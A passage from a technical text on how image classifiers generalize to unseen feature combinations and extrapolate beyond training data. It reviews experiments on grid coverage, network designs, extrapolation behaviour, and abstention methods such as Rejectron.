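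Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, ran an early experiment of this kind. One of their datasets shows five car models from five ranges of angle, giving 25 combinations. They withheld five combinations for testing, with each model and each range appearing once. They then trained networks to identify both the model and the angle, using different numbers of the remaining combinations. The total number of training images stayed the same, so more combinations meant fewer images of each. Adding combinations slightly lowered accuracy on familiar ones, because the networks had more variety to learn, but substantially raised accuracy on the withheld ones. The pattern was the same for photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable.

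### A grid of two features

In the experiments accompanying their 2025 theorem on factored representations, Uselis and colleagues also varied the size of the grid. Two features have n values each, and every value appears in k combinations during training. With k = 2, the training cells form the same closed loop as in the theorem's proof, and a larger k gives a wider band. With n = 10 and k = 3, training covers 30 combinations and the test covers the other 70. The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks with one output per feature from scratch on drawings of simple shapes, coloured digits and computer-generated scenes.

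On small grids with n = 3 and k = 2, the networks were almost always right on familiar combinations, but their accuracy at naming digits fell by about 78 percentage points on unseen ones, to roughly 22%, which is worse than guessing among three digits. This may be because each colour appears with two of the three digits in training and with the third in the test pictures, so a network that uses colour as evidence about the digit will rule out the correct answer. In every dataset, accuracy on at least one feature fell much less, by only 3 points for the orientation of abstract shapes and 17 for the colour of objects in rendered rooms.

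Accuracy improved as k increased. The table shows accuracy on unseen combinations, averaged over the two features, for networks trained on 60,000 images. A vision transformer is a newer type of image network that splits a picture into patches and learns how the patches relate.

| Images | Combinations seen per value | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 4 of 10 | 66.0% | 71.0% |
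| Coloured digits | 8 of 10 | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| Abstract shapes | 13 of 14 | 80.1% | 66.0% |

In the last row, only 14 of 196 combinations are missing from training, and the better network still gets a fifth of its answers on those 14 wrong.

These figures overstate how well the networks would do in practice. Uselis and colleagues checked each network on the test combinations after every pass through the training data and reported its best result. They did this to find out what the networks could do under favourable conditions, but a developer who has no pictures of the missing combinations can't choose a network this way.

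### More images or more combinations

To test whether more data would help, Uselis and colleagues increased the number of training images fourfold on grids with n = 3 and k = 1, using up to 120,000 images. Accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60 to 80 points below accuracy on familiar ones.

I don't think the test with k = 1 could have come out differently. Each digit has its own colour, just as each animal has its own background in the uncovered version of the cow and camel example, so the two labels match in every training picture. If both outputs learn the same rule, at most one of them can be right about an unseen combination, so their average accuracy can't exceed 50% however many pictures there are.

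A second, more informative test used photographs of real objects with n = 3 and k = 2. The six training combinations connect every row of the grid to every column, so under an additive rule they determine the other three. More images of the same combinations still brought no improvement, but raising n or k did.

*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan et al., 2026) uses more complicated pictures. Each scene contains three to six objects, and the model answers questions about them, such as how many objects of a certain kind there are. In one dataset, an object is defined by its shape, size and material, which gives 192 types. The researchers withheld 20% of the types and always trained on 40,000 images. The model combined DINOv2, a large network that other researchers had trained on unlabelled images, with a smaller network that learned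 to answer the questions from DINOv2's features. Its accuracy on scenes of withheld types was 85.4% when the training images covered 80% of the types, 70.3% when they covered 40%, and 55.4% when they covered 20%. Some of the correct answers are lucky guesses, since a model can often guess the answer from the question alone.

Across three datasets, nearly all models trained on about 16,000 images with the widest variety of objects did at least as well as models trained on 40,000 images with half the variety. But variety helped only when there were enough images. On one dataset, all three levels of variety gave similar results with up to about 8,000 training images.

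In a control experiment, the question-answering network received a list of each object's true properties instead of DINOv2's features. When trained on 80% of the types, it answered questions about the withheld types almost perfectly. When trained on 20%, its accuracy on withheld types barely approached 80%, although it was still nearly perfect on familiar types. Better vision alone would therefore not solve the problem, because the network that uses the features can also learn rules that work only for familiar combinations.

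Image generators behave similarly. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (November 2026) trained models to draw simple objects with requested properties and used a program to check the drawings. With the total number of images fixed, including more combinations of colour and shape improved the drawings of unseen combinations. Including more images of each combination did not consistently improve them. With about 15,000 images, around 40% of drawings were correct when each shape appeared in two colours, between 59% and 100% with four colours, and 100% with six or more.

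The pair of shape and number of objects was an exception. Neither property was drawn correctly more often as coverage increased, and even with 75% of combinations in training, only 10% of the drawings had the right shape. Most of these drawings contained touching objects, which the checking program counted as one.

This is evidence about generation, not classification. A generator receives colour and shape as separate inputs and has to learn what each one controls, while a classifier receives only the picture and has to work out which parts of it matter for which label. We therefore can't assume that a classifier needs the same number of combinations.

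### Where the error arises

A network can fail on an unseen combination because its features don't encode the digit, or because its last layer classifies the features incorrectly even though they do encode it. To separate these causes, Uselis and colleagues kept the trained features fixed and fitted a new linear classifier to them, using pictures of all combinations, including the withheld ones. They describe three phases as coverage of the grid increases.

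| Combinations in training | New classifier, fitted on all combinations | Original network, unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | below 80% | about chance |
| 25% to 75% | about 100% | 60% to 80% |
| Over 75% | about 100% | above 90% on most datasets |

In the first phase, the features are poor. In the second, they contain the information, but the original last layer doesn't use it correctly for new combinations. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of Waterbirds networks that had the same problem. Retraining is the remedy here too, and it again requires examples of the missing combinations. In the third phase, a sum of one vector per value explains more than 80% of the variation in the features, and the original last layer also works for most new combinations.

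The results don't establish that additive features cause the high accuracy, because wider coverage could produce both. The percentages also depend on the size of the grid. Uselis and colleagues found that accuracy rose with n when k was fixed, even though training then covered a smaller share of the grid. Two combinations per value are 67% of a grid with three values and 20% of a grid with ten, yet the larger grid gave better results. The percentages therefore don't imply that a vocabulary of a thousand objects and a thousand settings requires three quarters of a million combinations.

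### How close a test item is to the training data

When items have more than two features, unseen combinations can differ in how unfamiliar they are. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) measure this in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* with an index c, the number of features that the most unfamiliar test items share with their nearest training item.

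Suppose objects vary in shape, size and colour, and we reserve the values "cube", "small" and "blue". Training then includes only objects with at most c reserved values.

| c | Missing from training | Nearest training items to a small blue cube |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | nothing | small blue cube |
| 2 | small blue cubes | small blue sphere, small red cube, large blue cube |
| 1 | every object with two or three reserved values | small red sphere, large blue sphere, large red cube |
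| 0 | every cube, every small object, every blue object | none shares any feature |

At c = 2, a network could succeed by learning "small and blue" as a single unit, because that pair occurs in training. At c = 1, no two reserved values occur together in training, so the network has to recognise each one separately. If each feature has only two values, training at c = 1 contains four of the eight combinations. Those four are just enough for an additive rule to determine the rest, so a failure at c = 1 doesn't mean the training data lacked the necessary information.

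Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 networks on six image datasets. They report keeping the amount and variety of training data fixed, so that any effect of c would not come from having more data. They chose their networks using held-out pictures of familiar combinations, as a developer would have to. Almost every network was perfect when training included all combinations, none succeeded at c = 0, and accuracy in between mostly rose with c. On two of the datasets, most networks did poorly at c = 1 but were close to 100% once c reached 2.

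At c = 1, on drawings of simple shapes, a ResNet-50 scored 24.7% on unseen combinations and the best standard network scored 56.1%. Both were nearly perfect on familiar combinations. The scores on unseen combinations are lower than those from two-feature grids partly because an answer counts as correct only if every feature is right. If a network gets each of five features right 90% of the time, independently, it gets all five right only 59% of the time.

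The result at c = 0 is limited evidence about whether the networks' features can distinguish new values. These networks choose from a fixed list of labels, and every test item requires at least one label that was never correct in training. Training therefore teaches a network not to give that label. On the simple shapes, every network scored exactly 0%, which would happen even if its features distinguished the new value.

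Longer training didn't close the gap at c = 1 and above. In a separate experiment that withheld combinations of two features at a time, the researchers trained a ResNet for up to 240 times as many steps as usual. It still fitted the training data, but its performance on the withheld combinations either levelled off short of perfect or got worse. Some pairs of features were hard for almost every network, especially shape and size, perhaps because changing an object's size also changes the details from which a network recognises its shape.

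### Separate parts for separate features

If networks fail because they mix features together, keeping the features apart should help. Madan and colleagues compared one network that predicted both car model and viewpoint with two separate networks, one for each task. The shared network was marginally better on familiar combinations, but the separate networks were much better on unseen ones. Their explanation is that recognising a car model requires units that respond to the model from any viewpoint, while judging the viewpoint requires units that respond to the viewpoint for any model, and a single unit can't do both.

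Using a separate network for every feature increased the number of parameters by 300% to 600% in the tests by Camposampiero and colleagues. They therefore designed a smaller version, the Attribute Invariant Network, in which each feature has its own first layer and its own output but everything in between is shared. During training, an error in predicting colour changes the first layer for colour and the shared part, but not the first layer for shape. This design adds 6.4% to 16% to the parameters of a ResNet-18, a smaller network than ResNet-50, and raised accuracy on unseen combinations by an average of 23.43 percentage points over the six datasets. The table shows four of these datasets.

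| Dataset | ResNet-18 | Attribute Invariant Network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle figures (I-RAVEN) | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| Photographed objects (MPI3D) | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| Rendered objects (CLEVR) | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |
| Rendered cars (Cars3D) | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |

The puzzle figures account for almost two fifths of the average gain. On the cars, even completely separate networks are wrong more than half the time. Separation removes one cause of mixing, but a network that predicts only shape can still use colour as a clue if the two are correlated in training.

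Both designs also require a list of the features in advance and a label for each. Camposampiero and colleagues removed the labels for two features of the photographed objects and corrupted two labels in 10% of the training examples. At c = 1, a ResNet-50 then scored 38.1%, the Attribute Invariant Network 46.8% and separate networks 71.1%. At c = 3, they scored 75.2%, 83.7% and 83.2%. The ranking at c = 1 therefore held despite some noise, though someone still had to list and label the remaining features.

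Kapl and colleagues tried separating objects instead of features. They compressed DINOv2's output into seven vectors, roughly one for each object and one for the background. This improved a small question-answering network's accuracy on withheld object types by 5.6 to 12.3 points on the dataset with 192 types. For a larger network, the change ranged from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 3.0. Much of the benefit seems to come from the compressed features being easier to use, which helps a larger network less.

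### Networks pretrained on large collections

Most developers now start from a network that someone else has trained on millions of images. Uselis and colleagues kept several such networks fixed and trained small classifiers on their features, again withholding some combinations from training. The table gives accuracy on unseen combinations of the abstract shapes. ImageNet is a standard collection of labelled photographs. The DINO networks learned from unlabelled images, and CLIP learned from captioned images from the web.

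| Pretrained network | 25% of combinations seen | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 55% | 65% | 75% | 82% |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 67% | 80% | 88% | 92% |
| Large transformer, DINOv2 | 70% | 83% | 91% | 95% |
| Large transformer, CLIP | 64% | 74% | 79% | 84% |

Pretraining helps, but coverage still matters for every network in the table. When the researchers estimated one vector per value, using only two combinations for each, CLIP did best on colours and DINOv2 did best on shape, size and orientation.

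In their 2026 paper, Uselis and colleagues reported a link between additive features and accuracy on unseen combinations. The link held whether they trained the linear classifiers on 0.1% or 99.9% of combinations. A network with random weights ranked near the bottom on both measures.

In contrast, Camposampiero and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet generally did worse than the same networks trained from scratch. On the simple shapes at c = 1, one ResNet scored 8.6% with pretraining and 21.3% without it. The main difference in method is that they continued to train the whole network on the new images, while the other study kept the pretrained features fixed. Further training may have replaced useful general features with ones that fit only the familiar combinations, but neither study tested this directly.

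Experiments on pretrained networks also give researchers less control over which combinations are unseen. Researchers withhold a combination from the small classifier, but the underlying network's pretraining data may have included it. This is unlikely for the abstract shapes, which Uselis and colleagues created themselves, and much more likely for common objects in common colours. But even a web-sized dataset does not contain every combination. Uselis and colleagues checked which adjectives and nouns occur together in LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images from the web. Most pairs they looked at never occurred together, including plausible ones such as "melted apple".

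It is harder to say how much coverage a large model needs. Nearly all the images in these experiments are synthetic or show objects in a controlled setting, and someone has listed and labelled the features that matter. Web photographs have no such list, so nobody can calculate k or c for them. They also vary in far more ways. Twenty features with ten values each have 10^20 combinations, and no collection could include three quarters of them.

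A result from Kapl and colleagues suggests that the share of object types needed in training falls as the number of features grows. Their dataset of rendered vehicles has many more features than the other two, and models trained on 80%, 40% or 20% of its object types did as well on the withheld types as on familiar ones. A clear gap appeared only when they reduced the shares to 10%, 5% and 1%. They think this is because many of the features hardly matter for answering the questions. If so, the models needed good coverage only of the few that do.

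## Inputs beyond the values seen in training

The test pictures in those experiments combined shapes, colours and angles that had nearly always appeared somewhere in training. A classifier may also meet values that training lacked, such as a patient older than anyone in the records. Learning to recombine familiar values doesn't help then, because the value itself is new. The classifier's accuracy depends on how it extrapolates beyond its training data and whether the true relation continues in the same way.

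### What counts as outside

"Extrapolation" can mean prediction outside the support of the training distribution, outside the range of some feature, or outside the convex hull of the training sample. In two dimensions, the convex hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the training points. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) defines extrapolation by the support, and *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines it by the hull.

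Suppose a learner has 1,000 training points drawn uniformly from a ring centered at (0, 0), with an inner radius of 1 and an outer radius of 2.

| Test point | Support | Hull of the sample | Range of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | outside | inside | inside |
| (1.41, 1.41) | inside | probably outside | inside |
| (1.9, 1.9) | outside | outside | inside |
| (3, 0) | outside | outside | outside |

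The centre of the ring is inside the convex hull and within the range of each coordinate, although the training distribution produces no points near it. The point (1.41, 1.41) is an ordinary training input close to the ring's outer edge, but the sample probably contains no points further out in that direction.

With many features, almost every new input is in this second position. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of the earlier ones unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them, which is roughly 670,000 points for 50 dimensions and 11 trillion for 100. The new point comes from the same distribution as the others, so this happens without any shift. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) made this observation earlier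 and explained that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its boundary.

Balestriero and colleagues found a similar pattern in photographs, using random subsets of the features that a trained network computes for ImageNet. The share of test photographs inside the convex hull of about a million training photographs was 90% with 10 features, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. Since networks classify such photographs well, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will perform.

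Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that activity in a network's last hidden layer varies along only a few underlying dimensions, and that most test points lie inside the hull in that layer. But he found that being inside the hull did not seem to be what mattered. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that all test images in image classification fall outside the hull, though only to a limited extent.

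Checking the range of each feature also produces false alarms. With 10,000 training examples and 1,000 independent continuous features, a new input from the training distribution has about an 18% chance of falling outside the observed range of at least one feature. The support of the training distribution is therefore the most useful reference, although a developer must usually estimate it from a sample.

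### How neural networks continue

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network computes a function made of linear pieces. As an input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, it eventually stays within one piece, and from there the output changes linearly.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the slope of a very wide two-layer network approaches a constant at a rate of one over the distance from the origin. In their experiments, predictions became almost perfectly linear just outside the training range. A network that learned y = x² between −2 and 2 and then continued with the slope at the edge would predict 12 at x = 4, where the correct value is 16, and 36 at x = 10, where the correct value is 100.

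If the true function is linear and the training support includes points in every direction from the origin, the network learns the function everywhere. In experiments, errors were much larger when one feature was constant in training or always had the same sign. Xu and colleagues note that a spurious correlation can leave some directions out of the training support, for instance when camels appear only in deserts. In the uncovered version of the cow and camel example, the training points lie in only two directions if both features are coded as +1 or −1.

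Designers can sometimes handle the nonlinear part of a problem themselves, so that the network only has to learn a linear function. For example, they can give it x² as an input. Xu and colleagues similarly argue that some networks that process graphs work on much larger graphs than those in training because their designers built the necessary nonlinear steps into the architecture or the inputs.

A ReLU classifier tends to grow more confident as an input moves far from the training data in a straight line. The probability it gives each class depends on the differences between the class scores, and these differences grow in proportion to distance. If one of two classes gains a lead of 0.5 per unit of distance, its probability is 73% at a distance of 2 and 99.3% at a distance of 10. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from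 the training data*, proved that confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction, under a mild condition on the slopes of the scores. Dividing all scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only makes the increase happen at a greater distance.

Radial basis function networks, by contrast, compute their scores as sums of bumps centred on training examples. Far from the data all the bumps fade, so the network assigns about the same probability to every class. A classifier that is highly confident far from the data may still be right, since a linear boundary that is correct near the data may also be correct further out, but its confidence is no evidence of this.

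Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on inputs that differed increasingly from the training data, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches of familiar objects. Across eight datasets, the predictions drifted towards a constant, usually close to the best prediction a network could make without using the input. For an ordinary classifier, that prediction is the frequency of each class in the training data, so confidence fell as the inputs became less like that data.

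One proposed explanation is that each layer responds mainly to the few input directions that mattered in training. Unfamiliar inputs align less well with these directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the network's biases, the constants it adds at each layer, which together produce an output close to the best constant prediction.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different ways an input can fall outside the training data. Suppose a classifier's score for "cow" over "camel" is 3s, where s measures how strongly the picture activates the learned feature. In typical training pictures, s is 1 or −1.

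| Input | s | Probability of the leading class |
|---|---|---|
| Typical training picture | 1 | 95% |
| Unfamiliar picture of ordinary size | 0.1 | 57% |
| Typical picture with every value multiplied by 10 | 10 | nearly 100% |

Hein and colleagues enlarge inputs without limit, as in the last row. They note that their theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. Kang and colleagues mostly study cases like the middle row, and their theory assumes inputs of limited size.

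The drift towards a constant offers little protection if an unfamiliar input strongly activates the features a network relies on. For example, if the network has learned to use the background, a cow on sand has an s of −1, and the network assigns a 95% probability to "camel". Kang and colleagues also found exceptions to the drift, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network.

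### Trees, Gaussian processes and networks compared

In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) compared twelve methods that predict a number together with an interval meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. In five of their seven datasets, all the test inputs lay beyond the training range of one variable. One of these datasets was for predicting the heating load of buildings. The glazing area was 40% in the test data and at most 25% in the training data. The table shows average predictions from one run.

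| Method | Predicted heating load at 40% glazing (kWh/m²) |
|---|---|
| Five neural networks, averaged | 24.5 |
| Two tree-based methods | 22.8 |
| Gaussian process | 21.9 |
| Observed value | 25.4 |

A decision tree divides the inputs into boxes and predicts one value for each box. It predicts the same value everywhere beyond its last split, so the tree-based methods predicted the load they had learned for 25% glazing. Their intervals also stayed the same, and for five tree-based methods they contained the true load only 2% to 4% of the time.

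A Gaussian process predicts from nearby training examples. It uses a kernel, a formula for how quickly the similarity between outcomes fades as their inputs get farther apart. Far from the training data, the prediction returns to a default value and its interval widens by an amount that depends on the kernel. On a dataset about ship engines, one kernel gave intervals that contained every test value but were twice as wide as the entire range of outcomes.

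The networks continued the upward trend, which worked well for heating load but was risky elsewhere. Averaged over all seven datasets, their typical error was 36% of the range of outcomes, compared with 18% for the best tree-based method. A tree-based prediction stays constant beyond the training inputs, so it can be badly wrong, but it can't go far beyond the outcomes in the training data.

None of these behaviours was reliable. Across the five extrapolation datasets, intervals from the eleven methods that always give one contained the true value 46% of the time on average. Tuning on the training data didn't solve the problem either. Improvements on held-out training data predicted improvements on new data from the same range, but were almost uncorrelated with improvements under the most severe shifts.

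### When a feature never changes in training

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies an extreme case called generalization on the unseen, in which the learner has all the data from one part of the input space and none from the rest. Many functions fit the training data perfectly, so the predictions elsewhere depend on which of these functions the training method produces.

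Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, each equal +1 or −1, and the correct label is their product. In training, x₁ is always +1.

| x₁ | x₂ | In training? | Correct label, x₁x₂ | x₂ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | no | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | +1 | −1 |

The rule "x₂ alone" fits all the training data but is wrong on every unseen input. The product is the XOR rule from the cat and dog example in different notation. A preference for rules with few features led to the right answer in that example, but it leads to the wrong one here because the label depends on both features.

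Any function of such features is a sum of products of features, each multiplied by a coefficient. Its degree is the number of features in its longest product, so x₁x₂ has degree two and x₂ has degree one. Among all functions that fit the training data, the min-degree interpolator has the smallest sum of squared coefficients on the longest products, then on the next longest, and so on.

Abbe and colleagues proved that some simple models learn approximately this function. One is the random features model, a network with a single hidden layer in which training changes only the output weights. The hidden units respond very weakly to long products, so reproducing such a product requires large output weights. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the fit with the smallest weights, so it avoids long products when shorter ones also fit the training data.

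They found the same tendency in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In one experiment with 15 features, the target was again a product of two of them, and training left out only the inputs where both of those features were −1. The transformer learned a function close to x₁ + x₂ − 1. This expression is correct for the three combinations in training but gives −3 instead of +1 for the fourth.

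In the uncovered version of the cow and camel example, the min-degree interpolator is the average of shape and background, because splitting the coefficient equally gives the smallest sum of squares. Its score is zero for every mismatched picture, which agrees with the earlier calculation that gradient descent favours neither label for such pictures.

The tendency is not universal. If the hidden units square their input, single features have no advantage over products of two. Very large learning rates can also weaken the tendency. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*, proved that different architectures favour low degree in different sets of basic functions, so a function that is simple for one architecture can be complicated for another.

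A few examples from the missing region can make a large difference. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a tiny fraction of long sequences to the training data greatly improved performance on long sequences. They suggest that a model trained only on three-digit additions may learn to ignore any further digits, whereas with a few five-digit additions in the training data, ignoring those digits would produce errors during training.

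### Transfer between polynomials

To prove the guarantee for low-degree polynomials mentioned earlier, Kalavasis and colleagues compare the training and test distributions with a third distribution that covers both. This third distribution must be log-concave, a class that includes normal distributions and uniform distributions on an interval. For true and learned functions of degree at most k, their inequality is

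test squared error ≤ C × T × S^(2k) × training squared error.

T is the largest ratio of the test density to the covering density, S is the largest ratio of the training density to the covering density, and C depends only on k. The ratio of the test density to the training density, which is infinite when support is missing, doesn't appear.

Suppose training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and test inputs are uniform between 2 and 3. A uniform distribution from 0 to 3 covers both, so S and T are both 3. We can calculate the worst possible increase in error exactly for this case, and it rises sharply with the degree of the functions. The squared error can grow by a factor of about 50 if both functions are straight lines, and about 3,200 if they are quadratic. A typical training error of 0.01 could become 0.07 for straight lines and 0.56 for quadratics.

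Kalavasis and colleagues also compared a degree-20 polynomial with a six-layer ReLU network, both trained to learn a product of two sine waves from data in a small rectangle. Outside the rectangle, the polynomial followed the pattern over a significant part of the area, while the network failed completely. The polynomial must also fail far enough from the rectangle, because sine waves stay between −1 and 1 and a non-constant polynomial grows without limit.

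The inequality is less useful for classifiers, because class labels give only the sign of a score. In the earlier example with two discs of animals, the scores z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 4z₂ fit the same training labels. But they differ by 3z₂, which is large throughout the training data, so the inequality allows them to have different signs on test animals.

If the training data include the scores themselves, we can guarantee a limit on label errors. The score might be, for example, the share of experts who called an animal a cow minus the share who called it a camel. Suppose the true score is at least 0.5 away from zero on every test input. A wrong label then requires an error of at least 0.5 in the learned score, so the test error rate is at most the test squared error divided by 0.25. With straight lines on the intervals above and a training squared error of 0.0001, the test error rate is at most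 50 × 0.0001 / 0.25, or 2%.

Kalavasis and colleagues trace the guarantee's failure on two-valued features to influence, which measures how much a function changes when a single feature flips. The error of the rule "x₂ alone" is x₂ − x₁x₂, and both features have a large influence on it. If the error instead depends only slightly on each of many features, it behaves like a polynomial of normally distributed variables, and a similar inequality holds. Each feature's influence must be small compared with the share of inputs that training covers. A developer can't check this directly, because influence depends on the error on all inputs, including unseen ones.

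### Using noise to see past the edge

Shen and Meinshausen (2023) found in *Engression* that noise in the training data can contain information about inputs outside the support, if the noise affects the input before the unknown function is applied.

Suppose doctors prescribe between 1 and 2 units of a drug, patients absorb up to one unit more or less than prescribed, and the response is the square of the absorbed dose. At a prescribed dose of 2, responses range from 1 to 9, so the data include responses to absorbed doses of up to 3. If patients instead absorbed exactly the prescribed dose, and the response was measured with an error of up to one unit, the responses at a dose of 2 would range from 3 to 5 and contain no information about the effect of a dose of 3.

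The records don't include the absorbed doses, but a learner can work out the curve if the noise is symmetric and has the same distribution at every dose, and if the response always increases with the absorbed dose. The median response at each prescribed dose gives the curve between 1 and 2. The learner can use this part of the curve to convert responses at a prescribed dose of 1 into absorbed doses, and so find how often patients absorb any given amount, up to 1, more than prescribed. These frequencies are the same at a prescribed dose of 2, so the learner can use them to match the responses there to absorbed doses up to 3.

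The average alone would lose this information, so engression trains a network to reproduce the whole distribution of outcomes at each input. Shen and Meinshausen tested it on air-quality data by training it to predict one pollutant from another, using only the lowest quarter of the second pollutant's values. Engression's predictions remained accurate for some distance beyond the training range. Predictions from ordinary regression with the same network architectures varied widely from one run to the next.

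Engression depends on where the noise enters the model. In the quadratic models analysed, it extrapolates in a straight line when the noise affects only the outcome. It also needs numerical outcomes. With two class labels, the data provide only one number at each input, the share of one label, and so contain much less information about the curve beyond the training range.

### Bounds from limits on the slope

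A more cautious approach is to calculate a range of possible values instead of a single prediction. Pfister and Bühlmann assume that the function is no more extreme outside the training support than inside it. In the simplest version, its slope in any direction stays between the smallest and largest slopes within the support.

Suppose training inputs run from 0 to 10, the function equals 50 at 10, and its slope in training is always between 2 and 5. Under the assumption, the function must be between 54 and 60 at 12, and between 70 and 100 at 20. Inside the support, the upper and lower bounds are equal, so the method leaves predictions there unchanged. Pfister and Bühlmann prove that, on a bounded input space, functions that satisfy the assumption can come arbitrarily close to either bound, so narrower bounds would require a stronger assumption.

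These bounds can sometimes determine a class label. If the label depends on whether the function is above 52, the function's value at an input of 12 is certainly above the threshold. If the threshold is 57 instead, the label for that input remains unknown.

The slope assumption fails for a function such as x², which keeps getting steeper. A second version limits the curvature instead. The curvature of x² is constant, so the bounds then give the exact value. The training data can't show which version is appropriate beyond the edge. They also contain no slope for a direction where the training inputs never vary, so this approach can't replace the missing values of x₁ in the example from Abbe and colleagues.

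## Testing for missing support and abstaining

A classifier that may abstain can avoid guessing where the training data don't determine the label. The impossibility theorems of Ben-David and colleagues don't apply to it, because they concern learners that must label every input. In the uncovered version of the cow and camel example, the learner would ideally label cows on grass and camels on sand, and abstain on the mismatched pictures. It is difficult to identify the right inputs to reject without knowing in advance what the training data left out.

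### Rejecting inputs on which fitting classifiers disagree

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, called this task PQ learning. The learner receives labelled inputs from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, and returns a classifier h together with a region S where it answers. If f is the true labelling rule, two quantities measure the result:

- the error rate, which is the probability under Q that x lies in S and h(x) ≠ f(x);
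- the rejection rate, which is the probability under P that x lies outside S.

For every P and Q and every rule f in the hypothesis class, the sum of the two must be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

The definition counts rejections on training inputs because no fixed limit is possible on test inputs: if the two supports don't overlap, the learner may have to reject every test input. The test rejection rate can exceed the training rejection rate by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between an event's probability under P and under Q. In the covered version this distance is 80%, but the density ratio is at most nine, which gives a better limit. A learner that rejects 1% of training inputs therefore rejects at most 9% of test inputs.

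Their algorithm, Rejectron, first chooses h by ERM. It then looks for another classifier in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with h on unrejected inputs that make up more than a share ε of the test sample. If it finds one, it rejects all inputs on which the two disagree and searches again. It stops when no such classifier remains.

Suppose the class contains thresholds, which output 0 below a cut-off and 1 at or above it. Training inputs are uniform from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10. The largest training example labelled 0 is at 3.9, the smallest labelled 1 is at 6.1, and ERM puts the cut-off at 5. Any cut-off between 3.9 and 6.1 would fit the training data equally well. Of 100 test inputs, 20 lie between 3.9 and 5, and 10 between 5 and 6.1. With ε at 5%, Rejectron proceeds as follows.

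| Round | Alternative cut-off | Test inputs in dispute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | just above 3.9 | 20 | reject inputs between 3.9 and 5 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 10 | reject inputs between 5 and 6.1 |
| 3 | none disagrees any more | 0 | stop and answer the other 70 |

All 70 answers are correct, and the algorithm rejects only 2.5% of the training distribution, namely the inputs between 3.9 and 4 and between 6 and 6.1. If only three test inputs had been between 5 and 6.1, the algorithm would have stopped after the first round and might have mislabelled those three.

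The guarantee holds because the true rule is one of the possible alternatives. If h disagreed with the true rule on more than 5% of the test sample within S, Rejectron would not have stopped. Rejectron never rejects a training example, so with enough training examples it rarely rejects new inputs from P.

In the uncovered version, Rejectron rejects both mismatched kinds of picture whichever of the four fitting classifiers ERM picks as h, because other fitting classifiers label them differently. It rejects them even if h is the shape rule, which would have labelled them correctly. In the covered version, the training sample includes all four kinds of picture, so only the shape rule fits and Rejectron rejects nothing.

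For thresholds, the learner could have rejected the whole gap without seeing any test inputs. This doesn't work for every class. If the rule answers 1 inside some unknown interval and 0 elsewhere, and all the training labels are 0, a tiny interval could lie between any two training examples. Classifiers that fit the training data then disagree almost everywhere, so the learner would have to reject almost every input. With unlabelled test inputs, it only has to reject the gaps that contain many of them.

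### Sample size and computing time

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with n examples from each distribution and a class of VC dimension d, Rejectron has a rejection rate of at most e and an error rate of at most 2e, where

e = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

For thresholds, d is 1. With δ at 5%, 10,000 examples from each distribution guarantee a rejection rate of at most 9.4% and an error rate of at most 18.7%. With a million examples from each, these limits fall to 1.1% and 2.2%.

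Without a shift, the error falls roughly in proportion to d/n. Here it falls only as √(d/n), so reducing it tenfold takes about a hundred times as much data instead of ten. For some classes no learner can do better, even with unlimited unlabelled test inputs. The problem is harder still when no classifier in the class is perfect. If the best one has an error rate of 2% on both distributions, no learner can guarantee error and rejection rates both below 5%.

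Rejectron needs at most 1/ε rounds, each with one call to ERM on a dataset that labels the training examples as h does and the remaining test inputs the opposite way. Each training example appears n + 1 times, so that disagreeing with h on even one of them outweighs any gain on the test inputs. With 10,000 examples of each kind, the dataset has about 100 million entries, unless the ERM method accepts weights instead of copies. The larger difficulty is that often no classifier fits such a dataset perfectly, and finding the one with the fewest errors can be intractable even for simple classes.

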